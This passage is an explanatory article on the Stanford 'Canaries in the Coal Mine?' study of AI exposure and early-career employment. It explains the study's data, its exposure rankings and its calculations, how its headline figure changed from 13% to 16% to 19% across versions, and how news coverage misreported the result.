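# The Stanford study behind the claim that AI cut entry-level employment by 13%

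## What did the Stanford study find, and where does the 13% come from?

*Canaries in the Coal Mine?* (2025), by Erik Brynjolfsson, Bharat Chandar and Ruyu Chen, is a study of US employment since the spread of generative AI, software such as ChatGPT that writes text or computer code on request. Its best-known result is a 13% relative decline in employment among workers aged 22 to 25 in the occupations most exposed to that technology. "Relative" means the figure measures how far these workers fell behind people of the same age in the least exposed occupations, not the share of jobs that disappeared. Several news outlets shortened this to the claim that AI had cut entry-level employment by 13%.

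All three authors are at Stanford University, where Brynjolfsson directs the Digital Economy Lab. They released the study as a working paper, a version economists circulate before journal publication, and have revised it twice. They compare workers whose jobs might show the effects of AI before anyone else's to the canaries that coal miners once took underground because poisonous gas overcame the birds before the men. Their data come from ADP, the largest payroll processor in the United States, whose records let them follow between 3.5 and 5 million workers from month to month.

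### Three terms

The study defines early-career workers as those aged 22 to 25. This age band is a rough proxy for entry-level workers, since it includes a 25-year-old with three years in the same job and excludes a 35-year-old who has just retrained as a junior programmer. It also excludes people who start work straight from school. In the current version of *Canaries in the Coal Mine?*, Brynjolfsson, Chandar and Chen (2026) looked at 18- to 21-year-olds separately and found a similar pattern, though the sample was smaller and the numbers more erratic. The study counts filled full-time jobs at every age, and a graduate still looking for a first job does not appear in the records.

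AI exposure is an estimate of how much of an occupation's work generative AI could do or speed up. The Stanford study's main source for this estimate is *GPTs are GPTs* (Eloundou and colleagues, 2023), which assessed the individual tasks that make up each occupation. That paper counted a task as exposed if a language model (the type of AI behind ChatGPT), alone or with extra software built on top of it, could at least halve the time the task takes without loss of quality. Brynjolfsson and his co-authors ranked occupations by this estimate and divided them into five groups, or quintiles. Software developers and customer service representatives are in the fifth, most exposed quintile, marketing and sales managers in the fourth, production supervisors in the third, stock clerks in the second, and nursing and home health aides in the first.

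An exposure score describes the tasks in a job, not whether an employer has adopted AI. Tellers get the same score at a bank that forbids chatbots as at a bank that has put one on every desk. The authors can't get adoption information through the payroll records either, because the firms in them are anonymous and nobody can match them to outside data on who has adopted AI.

A relative decline is a fall measured against a comparison group, so it can happen even if nobody loses a job. Suppose two occupations each employ 100 young people. Three years later, the first still employs 100 and the second employs 115. Employment in the first has declined by 13% relative to the second, because 100 is 13% less than 115.

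Part of the gap in the ADP records came from an actual fall in employment. Brynjolfsson and colleagues found that between late 2022 and July 2025, employment of 22- to 25-year-olds fell by 6% in the two most exposed quintiles and grew by at least 6% in the other three taken together. The 6% fall is the closest figure in the paper's first version to a count of lost jobs, and it is less than half the widely reported 13%.

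### Three versions, three figures

The 13% figure dates from August 2025. Brynjolfsson and colleagues raised it to 16% that November, after adding two more months of data, and to 19% in their August 2026 revision.

| Date of version | Last month of data | Headline figure |
|---|---|---|
| 26 August 2025 | July 2025 | 13% |
| 13 November 2025 | September 2025 | 16% |
| 12 August 2026 | June 2026 | 19% |

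The last column combines two measures, so its figures are not all directly comparable. The first two are regression estimates that adjust for changes affecting each firm as a whole, while the 19% is a simpler comparison of employment growth in more and less exposed occupations. By that simpler measure, the gap was already 15% in the July 2025 data, so it widened by four percentage points over the next eleven months, not six.

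For the most part, the authors also became more cautious about their evidence. In August 2025 they reported that AI exposure had not meaningfully predicted young workers' employment in the years before language models were widely used. A year later they reported that more and less exposed occupations had shown some diverging trends before ChatGPT's release in November 2022, particularly around the pandemic. They added that the gap shrinks when they account for education and is larger in the ADP sample than in national surveys. In a February 2026 note, *Canaries, Interest Rates, and Timing*, Brynjolfsson, Chandar and Chen (2026) had already written that AI was not the sole determinant of employment, adding that "we do not encourage others to interpret our results in that way".

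### The six facts

Every version presents its results as six facts, but the list is not the same list. In 2025 it opened with the decline among young workers in exposed occupations. The 2026 list opens with the absence of general job losses:

1. The authors find no evidence of widespread job loss from AI across the economy: between November 2022 and June 2026 employment in their sample grew by about 6%, and by about 4% even in the most exposed quintile.
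2. Employment of 22- to 25-year-olds in exposed occupations is 19% lower than it would be if it had grown like that of their less-exposed peers, and experienced workers show no comparable gap.
3. The gap has widened steadily since the authors first described it in August 2025.
4. It comes mainly from firms hiring fewer young workers into these occupations, and not from more of those workers leaving or losing their jobs.
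5. The declines cluster in occupations where people mostly use AI to do tasks in a person's place; where they mostly use it to help a person do the work, employment is flat or rising.
6. The change shows up in the number of jobs and very little in base pay, a measure that excludes bonuses, overtime and company shares.

The third and fourth items are new. They replace two facts from the 2025 list: that the gap remains after controlling for events at each firm, and that it appears across different ways of constructing the sample. Both claims are still in the text of the 2026 paper, but the authors now describe the first more weakly, as "directionally consistent" with the main result, because its estimates turned out to depend a good deal on how they process the data.

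The first two facts are consistent because the group in question is small. Workers aged 22 to 25 made up 7.4% of employment in the sample in November 2022, according to the Stanford Digital Economy Lab's *Canaries dashboard*, which updates the main results every month. A large shortfall in some of this group's occupations therefore has little effect on total employment.

### The headline and the abstract

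On the day the paper came out, the technology site Tech.co covered it under the headline "Study: Entry-Level Employment Has Dropped By 13% Due to AI" (Nicole Mousicos, 2025, *AI Has Caused Entry-Level Employment to Drop, Says Study*). The paper's abstract reports "a 13 percent relative decline in employment" among workers aged 22 to 25 in the most exposed occupations, which remained after accounting for events at each firm. The headline omits the age group, the limit to the most exposed occupations, and the fact that the decline was relative.

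The headline's omission of the age group matters least, because the authors treat 22- to 25-year-olds as a proxy for entry-level workers. Its omission of the occupations matters far more, because entry-level employment as a whole includes young health aides, whose numbers in the ADP records were growing faster than those of their older colleagues, and young stock clerks, whose numbers followed much the same path as those of other stock clerks. The authors described overall employment of 22- to 25-year-olds in August 2025 as stagnant. By June 2026 it was about 2% below its November 2022 level, while employment in every older age group had grown. No version of the paper reports a 13% fall in entry-level employment as a whole.

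Omitting the word "relative" removes the comparison, so a gap between two groups of young workers reads as a drop in the number of jobs. Mousicos restored the ages and occupations in the body of the article, but not the comparison. The article's opening sentence also described the figure as a fall in "employment rates". An employment rate is the share of a population that has work, and it cannot be calculated from ADP's records, which cover only people on a payroll.

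The headline said "Due to AI", but the authors did not claim this in 2025. They called their results consistent with the hypothesis that generative AI had begun to affect entry-level employment, and they cautioned that other factors might account for part of what they saw. Some of their wording did encourage the headline's reading. The August 2025 abstract described evidence consistent with a "significant and disproportionate impact" of the "AI revolution" on entry-level workers, and the subtitle promised facts about the "Employment Effects of Artificial Intelligence", which assumes that AI is the cause. The revised paper keeps that subtitle, but its abstract now presents the facts as early, descriptive indicators and states that they are not causal estimates. *No Widespread Displacement, but the AI Employment Gap for Young Workers* (Brynjolfsson, Chandar and Chen, 2026), a summary published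 with the revision, says of whether AI is causing the changes: "We cannot yet answer that question definitively."

Mousicos went further and wrote that a company's attitude to AI was a key factor, with firms that see it as a replacement for people hiring less. This confuses an occupation's exposure to AI with a company's adoption of it. The researchers sorted occupations, not companies, by whether people in recorded conversations with Claude, Anthropic's AI model, mostly handed over the occupation's tasks or mostly asked for help with them. They had no data on any company's attitude.

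The 13% figure was still being reported a year later. On 7 August 2026, five days before the latest revision, the Indian magazine Business Today reported in *The AI hiring crisis* (2026) that employment had initially fallen by around 13% and that the decline had since reached 16% or 17%. The article drew on an interview that Brynjolfsson had given to the consulting firm McKinsey. It gave the age range as 22 to 26 and also left out the comparison group.

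## What data and what ranking of occupations does the study use?

Brynjolfsson, Chandar and Chen compare young workers in occupations that are more and less exposed to AI. They use ADP's payroll records to count how many people of each age work in each occupation every month. The exposure scores come from separate research unrelated to payrolls, and the study links them to the ADP data through the occupation codes used in official US statistics.

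### From payroll records to a sample

In any month, the study covers fewer than a fifth of the more than 26 million people in the United States who work for clients of the payroll provider ADP. Brynjolfsson and colleagues include only full-time workers under 70 with positive earnings, at firms that have pay records for every month from January 2021 to June 2026. Requiring records for every month creates a balanced panel, meaning that the same firms appear throughout, so a firm that joins or leaves ADP isn't mistaken for one that hired or dismissed its whole staff. ADP Research, the company's research arm, said the 2025 version covered thousands of firms.

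To study the years before ChatGPT, the authors use a longer panel of firms that have been in the data since January 2018. This panel is smaller because fewer firms stayed in business and with ADP for eight and a half years.

The study counts matches between a worker and a firm, so someone with full-time jobs at two firms in the sample counts twice. Fewer than 0.1% of workers have two such jobs in any month. Ages are slightly imprecise because, for privacy reasons, the researchers see only a worker's year of birth. They assign birth months in line with national birth statistics, so some people enter or leave the 22-to-25 age group a few months early or late.

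Identifying workers' occupations takes more guesswork. ADP's records contain over 7,000 standardized job titles, such as "Plant documentation control specialist". The company's research team assigns each title a code from the government's Standard Occupational Classification, using the job description, industry, location and other information. Some results look odd, such as chief executives being the largest occupation in the most exposed quintile, ahead of customer service representatives. This suggests that the chief executive code includes many other senior titles. It probably has little effect on the results for workers aged 22 to 25, because few of them hold such titles.

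### Missing job titles

About 30% of workers in the sample have no job title, and so no occupation. The August 2025 version of the study left these gaps, but the 2026 version fills them where it can from the worker's own history, using the most recent earlier occupation code or, if there is none, the next later one. For example, if an employee's record has no title in 2022 and "accountant" from 2024 onwards, the study now counts that person as an accountant in 2022. Workers who never have a title are still excluded.

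Brynjolfsson and colleagues report the main result under three treatments of the gaps. The figures are for 22- to 25-year-olds in the most exposed quintile:

| Treatment of missing titles | Employment in June 2026 (November 2022 = 1) |
|---|---|
| Leave these workers out | 0.92 |
| Fill with an earlier code only | 0.93 |
| Fill with an earlier code, then a later one (main method) | 0.88 |

Employment in the least exposed quintiles grew under all three methods, and the authors conclude that the choice of method does not drive their findings. This is true of the direction of the result but less so of its size. Employment in the most exposed quintile fell by 12% with the main method and by 8% without any filling.

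Part of the difference may be an artifact of filling in missing job titles from later records. A worker without a title in November 2022 has three and a half years of later records that could supply one, while a worker without a title in June 2026 has none. This method therefore tends to add more people to the starting count than to the final count, which makes a decline look steeper. The same thing happens in less exposed occupations, so comparing the groups should cancel some of the effect, though not necessarily all of it.

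Missing job titles would be a more serious problem if they had become increasingly common among young workers over the period, because that alone could produce a false decline in their employment. The authors found no notable difference between age groups in the trend in missing titles. They found larger differences between industries, and a spike in September and October 2025 that their method reduces but does not remove. They acknowledge that they cannot prove the titles are missing at random.

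### How the sample differs from the US economy

Keeping only firms that appear in every month makes the sample grow faster than the economy. Firms that closed between 2021 and 2026 are missing from it by design, and the survivors probably did better than average. The paper compares total employment growth from November 2022 to June 2026 in its own samples and in the official payroll figures of the Bureau of Labor Statistics:

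| Series | Change in employment |
|---|---|
| ADP, balanced panel (main sample) | +6.3% |
| Official payrolls, all nonfarm jobs | +3.1% |
| Official payrolls, private sector | +2.8% |
| ADP, unbalanced sample | −3.7% |

The unbalanced sample includes firms that joined or left ADP during the sample period, so its total changes with ADP's client list as well as with hiring. Neither ADP series is a good guide to total US employment. The authors cite 6% growth to support their first fact, that there was no widespread job loss, so the 3.1% growth in official payrolls is stronger evidence for it.

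The comparison between more and less exposed occupations is more reliable, since both groups of workers come from the same set of firms. Brynjolfsson and colleagues repeated it without balancing the panel, and again with part-time and temporary workers included, and found much the same pattern each time.

Compared with the Census Bureau's statistics on US firms, the sample also has too much manufacturing and wholesale trade and too little retail, hotel and restaurant work. Manufacturing accounts for 23.3% of the observations, retail for 5.9%, and leisure and hospitality for 3.9%. The sample overrepresents large firms, and very few of its firms have fewer than ten employees. The shortage of small firms could affect the main result. Applications to start new businesses have run well above their pre-pandemic level, and if some entry-level office jobs have moved from established companies to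 new small ones, the ADP data would show the lost jobs but not the new ones. The authors raise this possibility and leave it to further research.

The sample also contains far more people in AI-exposed occupations than the country does. The gap is widest for young women. These are the shares of 22- to 25-year-old workers in the two most exposed quintiles in 2022, in ADP's records and in two government household surveys:

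| | ADP sample | Current Population Survey | American Community Survey |
|---|---|---|---|
| Men | 50.8% | 31.4% | 34.0% |
| Women | 65.8% | 37.8% | 41.4% |

Having too many workers from exposed occupations in the sample does not by itself widen the gap between exposed and unexposed occupations, because the study tracks growth within each group. But it does distort the total for the whole age group. The 2% fall in overall employment of 22- to 25-year-olds gives the shrinking occupations more weight than they have in the national workforce, so it is not an estimate for all young Americans. The gap may or may not be as wide in the national surveys.

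### ADP's role

ADP provided the data and also supports the researchers' institution, the Stanford Digital Economy Lab. It is a member of the lab's corporate affiliate programme and sponsors another research project there, which the authors describe as unrelated to this paper. The lab publishes its monthly dashboard with ADP Research.

ADP has the right to review the paper before publication. Brynjolfsson and colleagues say the review is meant to prevent the disclosure of confidential information, and nothing in their statement gives ADP a say over the conclusions. The data agreement bars them from releasing the payroll records, which limits outside scrutiny. Other economists can download results by occupation from the dashboard and ask for the computer code, but they cannot rerun the analysis on the original records unless ADP gives them access as well.

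### How an occupation gets its exposure score

The score begins with O\*NET, a public database that breaks US occupations into tasks. *GPTs are GPTs* uses a version that lists 19,265 tasks across 1,016 occupations. For example, one of a computer systems engineer's tasks is "Monitor system operation to detect potential problems."

Each task receives one of three ratings:

- **E0, no exposure.** A language model would not halve the time the task takes, or would lower the quality of the result. Tasks that need a lot of human contact, such as demonstrations in person, also go here.
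- **E1, direct exposure.** A chatbot such as ChatGPT could halve the time with no loss of quality. Translating a text and summarizing a medium-length document are typical cases.
- **E2, exposure with extra software.** The chatbot alone would not be enough, but it is easy to imagine a program built on top of it that would halve the time, for example one that searches a company's own files. Tasks that require a system to read or create images count as E2 too.

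Work is of equal quality if the person receiving it would not notice or care that a language model had helped. The raters had to imagine a worker of average skill with a laptop and OpenAI's best model at the time. They had to assume that the model accepted at most 2,000 words of input and had no information about the past year unless someone supplied it.

Eloundou and colleagues collected two sets of ratings. They produced one set themselves, together with contractors who had experience judging OpenAI's models. GPT-4, then OpenAI's newest model, produced the other using a slightly adapted version of the same instructions. The Stanford study uses the GPT-4 ratings.

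The next step turns the ratings into a number. An E1 task counts as 1, an E2 task as 0.5 and an E0 task as 0. E2 tasks get half marks because someone still has to invest in the extra software. O\*NET marks some of an occupation's tasks as core and others as supplemental, and core tasks carry double weight. The occupation's score, which the paper calls beta, is the weighted average:

β = (weight of E1 tasks + 0.5 × weight of E2 tasks) ÷ total weight of all tasks

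Take an invented job, a box-office assistant at a small theatre, with six core tasks and four supplemental ones:

| Task | Weight | Rating | Contribution |
|---|---|---|---|
| Answer customers' emails | 2 | E1 | 2 |
| Write the monthly newsletter | 2 | E1 | 2 |
| Find bookings in the theatre's records | 2 | E2 | 1 |
| Turn booking data into a weekly sales report | 2 | E2 | 1 |
| Check other venues' current prices online | 2 | E2 | 1 |
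| Greet visitors and check tickets at the door | 2 | E0 | 0 |
| Copy details from scanned invoices | 1 | E2 | 0.5 |
| Search old contracts for a clause | 1 | E2 | 0.5 |
| Restock the programme stand | 1 | E0 | 0 |
| Set out chairs | 1 | E0 | 0 |
| **Total** | **16** | | **8** |

The score is 8 ÷ 16, or 0.50. Counting only the E1 tasks would give 0.25, and counting the E2 tasks in full would give 0.75. Eloundou and colleagues treat those two scores as the lower and upper bounds of exposure.

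A score of 0.50 does not mean that a machine could do half of this assistant's job or that the theatre needs half as many assistants. The rating guide lists an allergist's task of prescribing medication as an example of E2, although a doctor would still have to make the final decision.

Brynjolfsson and colleagues converted the scores from the 2018 edition of the government's occupation codes to the 2010 edition that ADP uses before forming their quintiles. In *GPTs are GPTs*, the median GPT-4 score across 750 occupations was 0.34, and a quarter of occupations scored above 0.50. The box-office assistant would therefore probably fall in the fourth quintile.

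### Who is at the top and the bottom

Mathematicians had the highest GPT-4 score, 1.00, followed by blockchain engineers, court reporters, proofreaders and correspondence clerks, all above 0.95. Neither the human raters nor GPT-4 found any exposed tasks in 34 occupations, including dishwashers, stonemasons, motorcycle mechanics and roofers' helpers.

The largest occupations in the top quintile of the ADP sample include chief executives, customer service representatives, accountants, human resources specialists and sales representatives. In the bottom quintile they are warehouse labourers, housekeepers, forklift drivers, packaging machine operators and groundskeepers. Lawyers are in the fourth quintile, and registered nurses and truck drivers are in the third.

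Ratings of individual tasks are not very reliable. GPT-4 and the human raters gave a task the same rating 65.6% of the time, and GPT-4's own ratings matched only 76% of the time when the researchers slightly changed the wording of the instructions. Averaging over all the tasks in an occupation evens out some of these errors, and the human and GPT-4 scores match much better for whole occupations. Some occupations' scores are still hard to believe. Eloundou and colleagues, for example, call it curious that barbers came out as fairly exposed. They also point out that their human raters knew language models well but did not come from a wide range of occupations, so the raters may have misjudged work they had never done.

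The scores also describe the technology of 2023. Current models can read far more than 2,000 words and look up today's news, so many tasks rated E2 then would be rated E1 now. But the ranking's age has one advantage for the Stanford study, because the raters finished before most of the employment changes took place, so those changes could not have influenced which occupations they called exposed.

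Exposure also rises with education, which is a harder problem. Occupations that require no formal qualification had an average GPT-4 score of 0.10, while those that typically require a bachelor's degree averaged 0.51. Ranking occupations by AI exposure therefore roughly ranks them by schooling too, so anything else that hurt young graduates after 2022 could look like an effect of exposure.

### How the Anthropic Economic Index classifies the use of AI

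The Stanford study uses the Anthropic Economic Index to see what people do with AI. For the index, researchers at Anthropic match several million conversations with Claude to the tasks in O\*NET. The index covers only one company's users and classifies conversations by subject, not by the user's job, so a student who asks for help with a bookkeeping exercise may count towards the figures for bookkeepers.

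Anthropic uses Claude itself to sort the conversations into six categories. The Stanford study treats two of them as automating use and three as complementary use:

| Category | Counts as | Example |
|---|---|---|
| Directive | Automating | Asking Claude to format a technical document |
| Feedback loop | Automating | Reporting a script's error messages back to Claude until it runs |
| Task iteration | Complementary | Drafting a marketing plan with Claude and asking for improvements |
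| Learning | Complementary | Asking how neural networks work |
| Validation | Complementary | Asking Claude to check a database query the user has written |
| None of the above | Neither | Any conversation that fits no other category |

Brynjolfsson and colleagues use these labels to rank occupations in three more ways: by how much people use Claude for an occupation's tasks relative to its number of workers, by the share of conversations that are automating, and by the share that are complementary. Accountants and receptionists rank high on automating use, while chief executives and registered nurses rank high on complementary use.

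The labels describe how someone used Claude in a conversation, not how that use affected anyone's job. An accountant who has Claude format a report is automating a task, but may spend the time saved on other work. Drafting a plan with Claude counts as complementary use, but a manager who does so may no longer need the junior colleague who used to write the first draft.

The data on some occupations are also sparse. In the two groups with the lowest complementary shares, the average occupation accounts for 0.01% and 0.09% of all conversations. General maintenance and repair workers are among both the least automating and the most complementary occupations. Automating use is also hard to separate from heavy use, because occupations in the highest automating group average 0.73% of conversations each, against 0.05% in the lowest. The authors therefore repeated the analysis without the occupations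 that people rarely use Claude for, and also estimated the three measures together. The contrast between automating and complementary use, their fifth fact, remained in both checks.

Their main results use the index's March 2025 release, which covers only Anthropic's consumer app. Three later releases, from September 2025 to April 2026, add the use of Claude through other companies' software. With those data, the decline still appears in occupations where AI is used more to automate work, but the results are mixed for occupations where it is used more to complement work.

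### Five other rankings

Because so much depends on how one ranks occupations, Brynjolfsson and colleagues repeated the comparison with five other measures of AI exposure:

- a score for how suitable an occupation's tasks are for machine learning, which Brynjolfsson and two co-authors published in 2018
- the AI Occupational Exposure index of 2021, which links what AI systems can do to the abilities each occupation requires
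- a 2023 variant of that index for language models
- a 2023 variant for image generators
- a 2025 score from people's conversations with Microsoft's Bing Copilot.

Under each of these other rankings, employment of 22- to 25-year-olds fell by 10% to 13% in the most exposed quintile between November 2022 and June 2026, and grew in the least exposed quintiles. These figures measure the fall in the number of workers, as does the 12% figure under the GPT-4 ranking. They are not comparable with the study's headline figure of 19% for the same period, which is a relative decline. Differences among older workers were again much smaller.

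The check makes it unlikely that the result comes only from quirks in GPT-4's ratings. The measures overlap a good deal, but not completely. When Eloundou and colleagues predicted their own scores from salaries and earlier measures of automation and AI exposure, 28% to 40% of the variation remained unexplained.

The agreement between the rankings is less helpful in deciding whether generative AI caused the decline. The 2018 score predates ChatGPT by four years and concerns machine learning in general, yet it produces much the same pattern as a ranking built around language models. A ranking by exposure to image generators does too, although few accountants or customer service representatives have much use for those tools. One explanation is that all these measures pick out the jobs that AI of any kind can affect. Another is that they all separate office work from manual work, and that young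 office workers fared badly in those years for several reasons at once.

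## How were the 13% and the 19% calculated?

Both figures come from the same company's payroll records and the same ranking of occupations by AI exposure, but they measure different gaps. The 19% comes from comparing young workers in the two most exposed quintiles with those in the other three, across all firms in the sample combined. The 13% comes from comparing the most exposed quintile with the least exposed one within the same firms, so a firm's overall growth or decline doesn't affect the result.

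### The kept-pace shortfall

Between November 2022 and June 2026, Brynjolfsson and colleagues found, employment of 22- to 25-year-olds fell by about 11% in the two most exposed quintiles and grew by about 10% in the other three. For every 100 young workers that each group had at the start, the exposed occupations had 89 at the end and the less exposed ones had 110. Dividing one by the other gives the headline figure:

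0.89 ÷ 1.10 = 0.81

Employment in the exposed occupations is 19% below the level it would have reached if it had grown as fast as employment in the less exposed ones. The two growth rates differ by 21 percentage points, but the shortfall is smaller because, with starting employment set at 100, it is a percentage of the 110 that employment would have reached.

The calculation is easier to picture with people. In November 2022 about 57% of the young workers in the sample were in the two most exposed quintiles. Out of 100 young workers in all occupations, that gives:

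| | Exposed (quintiles 4 and 5) | Less exposed (quintiles 1 to 3) | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| November 2022 | 57 | 43 | 100 |
| June 2026 | 51 | 47 | 98 |
| June 2026, if exposed occupations had kept pace | 63 | 47 | 110 |

The shortfall is 12 workers out of 63. About six of the 12 come from a drop in employment from 57 to 51, and the other six from growth that did not happen.

The bottom row is a benchmark that assumes employment of young workers as a whole could have grown by 10%, close to the fastest growth of any older age group in the sample (11%, for workers aged 35 to 40). The payroll records don't show that firms would have wanted that many young people if generative AI had never appeared.

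Some of the growth in the less exposed occupations may also come from the decline in the exposed ones. Suppose two of the 47 young people in less exposed jobs are graduates who looked for office work, found none and took warehouse jobs. Without them, the less exposed occupations would have grown by about 5%, and the shortfall would be between 15% and 16%. Each of these graduates is counted twice in the shortfall, as a missing office worker and as an extra warehouse worker. Brynjolfsson and colleagues found no meaningful change in how often workers switch between quintiles, but that measure would miss graduates whose first job is in a warehouse, because they haven't switched.

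### The same 19% without a fall in employment

Because the shortfall is a ratio, very different labour markets can produce it. Only the top row of this table is real:

| Exposed occupations | Less exposed occupations | Calculation | Shortfall |
|---|---|---|---|
| −11% | +10% | 0.89 ÷ 1.10 | 19% |
| No change | +23.5% | 1.00 ÷ 1.235 | 19% |
| +5% | +30% | 1.05 ÷ 1.30 | 19% |
| −35% | −20% | 0.65 ÷ 0.80 | 19% |

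The headline figure is a ratio, so it could be the same in a boom that added jobs everywhere and in a slump that destroyed a third of exposed jobs and a fifth of the rest. To know whether jobs disappeared, readers also need the two growth rates.

### Comparing workers within the same firm

The kept-pace shortfall has a weakness. Young people in exposed and less exposed occupations often work for different employers, and those employers can do well or badly for reasons unrelated to AI. Take two invented companies, one that makes software and one that runs warehouses:

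| Young workers, before and after | Exposed | Less exposed |
|---|---|---|
| Software company, shrinks by 25% | 80 → 60 | 20 → 15 |
| Warehouse company, grows by 25% | 20 → 25 | 80 → 100 |
| Both together | 100 → 85 | 100 → 115 |

The combined figures give 0.85 ÷ 1.15 = 0.74, a shortfall of 26%, even though neither company treated its exposed workers differently from the rest. The software company lost business and cut both groups of workers by a quarter, while the warehouse company expanded both groups by equal percentages.

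To remove differences of this kind, Brynjolfsson and colleagues based their August 2025 headline on what economists call a Poisson event-study regression. They ran it separately for each age group. In slightly condensed notation, the equation is:

log E[y(f,q,t)] = α(f,q) + β(f,t) + γ(q,t)

Here f stands for a firm, q for an exposure quintile and t for a month. E means "expected value of". The published equation also has an error term, and it has a sum over quintiles and months in place of γ(q,t).

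| Term | What it stands for | What it does |
|---|---|---|
| y(f,q,t) | The number of workers of the given age in one quintile at one firm in one month | This is the number to explain |
| α(f,q), the firm-quintile effect | A constant for each quintile at each firm | Removes lasting differences in staffing, such as a bank that always has more tellers than cleaners |
| β(f,t), the firm-time effect | A value for each firm in each month | Removes whatever raises or lowers all quintiles at a firm by the same percentage, such as a lost contract or a general hiring freeze |
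| γ(q,t) | A value for each quintile in each month, shared by all firms | Measures how far employment in that quintile has moved relative to quintile 1 since the base month |

The authors set γ to zero for quintile 1 and for the base month, so every estimate is a comparison with both. The base month was October 2022 in the 2025 versions and is November 2022 in the current one. "Event study" means that the regression estimates a separate γ for every month before and after the base month, so readers can see when a gap opens.

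A Poisson regression suits the data because many firms have months with no young workers in a given quintile. An ordinary regression on logarithms can't include those months, since zero has no logarithm. Poisson regression uses the logarithm of the expected number of workers, which is above zero even when the actual number is zero.

For the two invented companies, the firm-time effects would account for the 25% cut at one and the 25% expansion at the other. They would leave no change for γ to measure, so the relative decline would be zero instead of 26%.

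The firm-time effects cannot remove anything that affects exposed and less exposed jobs differently within one firm. In August 2025, Brynjolfsson and colleagues themselves gave the example of companies that may have hired too many people into exposed occupations after the pandemic and then cut back. A company that did this while keeping its warehouse staff would show a relative decline in exposed jobs even if it had never used AI.

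The same controls can also remove job losses that AI caused. If a call-centre company loses customers to chatbots and cuts every group of staff by the same percentage, the firm-time effect absorbs all of those job losses. A company whose young workers are all in one quintile also contributes nothing to the estimate, because it has no other quintile to compare them with.

The 13% figure comes only from firms with at least ten workers aged 22 to 25 in every month. Each quintile at a firm also needed at least 100 worker-months over the whole period, or about two young workers at any one time. Both rules make large employers more likely to be included.

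### From log points to percentages

The regression results are in log points. One log point is a change of 0.01 in a natural logarithm. The percentage change for a coefficient γ is 100 × (e^γ − 1), where e is about 2.718. A coefficient of −0.12 is a fall of 12 log points, or 11.3%, because e^−0.12 ≈ 0.887.

A fall in log points is always a smaller fall in per cent. In both 2025 versions of the study, however, the headline percentage is larger than the log-point figure in the text:

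| Version | Fall in log points | Same fall in per cent | Headline |
|---|---|---|---|
| August 2025 | 12 | 11.3% | 13% |
| November 2025 | 15 | 13.9% | 16% |

Neither the introduction nor the section on the regression shows, in either version, how the authors got from log points to the headline. One calculation that fits both pairs is to leave out the minus sign: e^0.12 − 1 is 12.7%, and e^0.15 − 1 is 16.2%. This measures how far the least exposed group is above the most exposed group, which is always a larger percentage than how far the most exposed group is below the least exposed. (115 is 15% more than 100, but 100 is only 13% less than 115.)

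The 13% may not have come from dropping the minus sign when converting log points to a percentage. An appendix to the current version gives the August 2025 estimate more precisely, as a fall of 11.7 log points. Converting that without the minus sign gives 12.4%, which rounds to 12%, not 13%. The ordinary conversion keeps the minus sign and gives a fall of 11.0%, so the study's 13% is about two percentage points larger than the regression estimate.

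### Why the authors changed the measure

In August 2026 Brynjolfsson and colleagues changed their headline figure from the within-firm regression estimate to the kept-pace shortfall, saying that the simpler comparison "requires no modeling choices". In the summary published with the revision, they also reported that after they improved their data processing, the raw patterns looked much as before, but the within-firm estimates were more sensitive to how they set up the calculation.

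The appendices show by how much. These are the estimates for workers aged 22 to 25, in log points relative to the least exposed quintile:

| Last month of data and firms included | Most exposed quintile | Fourth quintile |
|---|---|---|
| July 2025, at least 100 worker-months per quintile | −11.7 (p = 0.02) | −10.5 (p = 0.02) |
| June 2026, at least 100 worker-months per quintile | −5.3 (p = 0.26) | −12.8 (p = 0.02) |
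| June 2026, at least 50 worker-months per quintile | −6 (not significant) | −12 (significant) |
| June 2026, minimal restrictions | −6.8 (p = 0.03) | −11.3 (p = 0.003) |

The p-value is the probability of getting an estimate at least this far from zero if there were no real difference. Economists usually call a result statistically significant when p is below 0.05.

Under the original rules for choosing firms, the estimate for the fifth quintile, the occupations most exposed to AI, fell from 11.7 to 5.3 log points. Its p-value is 0.26, which means that an estimate at least this large would occur by chance about one time in four if there were no effect. The estimate for the fourth quintile rose from 10.5 to 12.8 log points and is now larger than the estimate for the more exposed fifth quintile.

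In November 2025, Brynjolfsson and colleagues wrote that their results were not sensitive to the rules for choosing firms. With the June 2026 data, the size of the estimates still varies little with those rules. The figure for the most exposed quintile stays between −5 and −7 log points whichever firms they include, but whether it is statistically significant now depends on the rules.

The drop from 11.7 to 5.3 reflects three changes combined: eleven more months of data, a better match between ADP's occupation codes and the exposure scores, and filled-in job titles where they had been missing. The better match may have moved some occupations between the fourth and fifth quintiles, which could explain why one estimate shrank and the other did not. This explanation is a guess, because the published comparison does not separate the effects of the three changes.

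If the researchers had kept the old measure and the old rules, their headline figure in August 2026 would have been a relative decline of about 5%, too uncertain to distinguish from zero. Instead, it rose to 19%. They were open about the weaker estimates, and a ratio of two growth rates is certainly easier to check than a regression with thousands of fixed effects. But the new figure lacks the control for how well each firm was doing, which made the old one interesting, so it includes every difference in performance between the firms that employ exposed young people and those that employ less exposed ones.

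Those differences now seem to matter a great deal. With minimal restrictions on which firms are included, the most exposed quintile has fallen 6.6% behind the least exposed within firms, but about 20 percentage points behind it in the sample as a whole. In August 2025, "Canaries in the Coal Mine?" described the within-firm estimate as similar in size to the gap in the raw data. This is no longer true of the most exposed quintile. The two calculations weight firms differently, so their results are not strictly comparable, but the difference between them suggests that much of the gap comes from slower growth at firms that employ many young people in highly exposed jobs. AI could be one reason for that slower growth, but the regression cannot show whether it is.

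The kept-pace shortfall also depends on where the quintiles are divided into two groups, which month is the starting point and how missing job titles are treated. The treatment of missing titles matters more than the dividing line, which makes little difference because the top and bottom quintiles alone are about as far apart as the two larger groups.

### What changed between July 2025 and June 2026

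Like for like, the headline measure rose from 15% to 19%. The 13% comes from the within-firm regression, whose log-point estimates appear in this table as percentages:

| Measure | Data to July 2025 | Data to June 2026 |
|---|---|---|
| Kept-pace shortfall | 15% | 19% |
| Within-firm decline, most exposed quintile | 11% | 5% |
| Within-firm decline, fourth quintile | 10% | 12% |

The 15% fits the figures Brynjolfsson and colleagues published at the time. They reported that employment fell 6% in the two most exposed quintiles, so a 15% shortfall requires growth of about 11% in the other three. That is within the 6% to 13% range they gave for the less exposed quintiles across all age groups.

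Even the four-point increase may come partly from the new data processing. The authors describe the 15% as the figure for the July 2025 "data vintage", which could mean the data as they stood that summer, before anyone filled in the missing job titles. Filling them in makes the fall in the most exposed quintile look steeper. The direction of the change is more certain than its size, because the gap also widened over the last year when the authors tracked it monthly in a single set of records.

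### The gap across occupations

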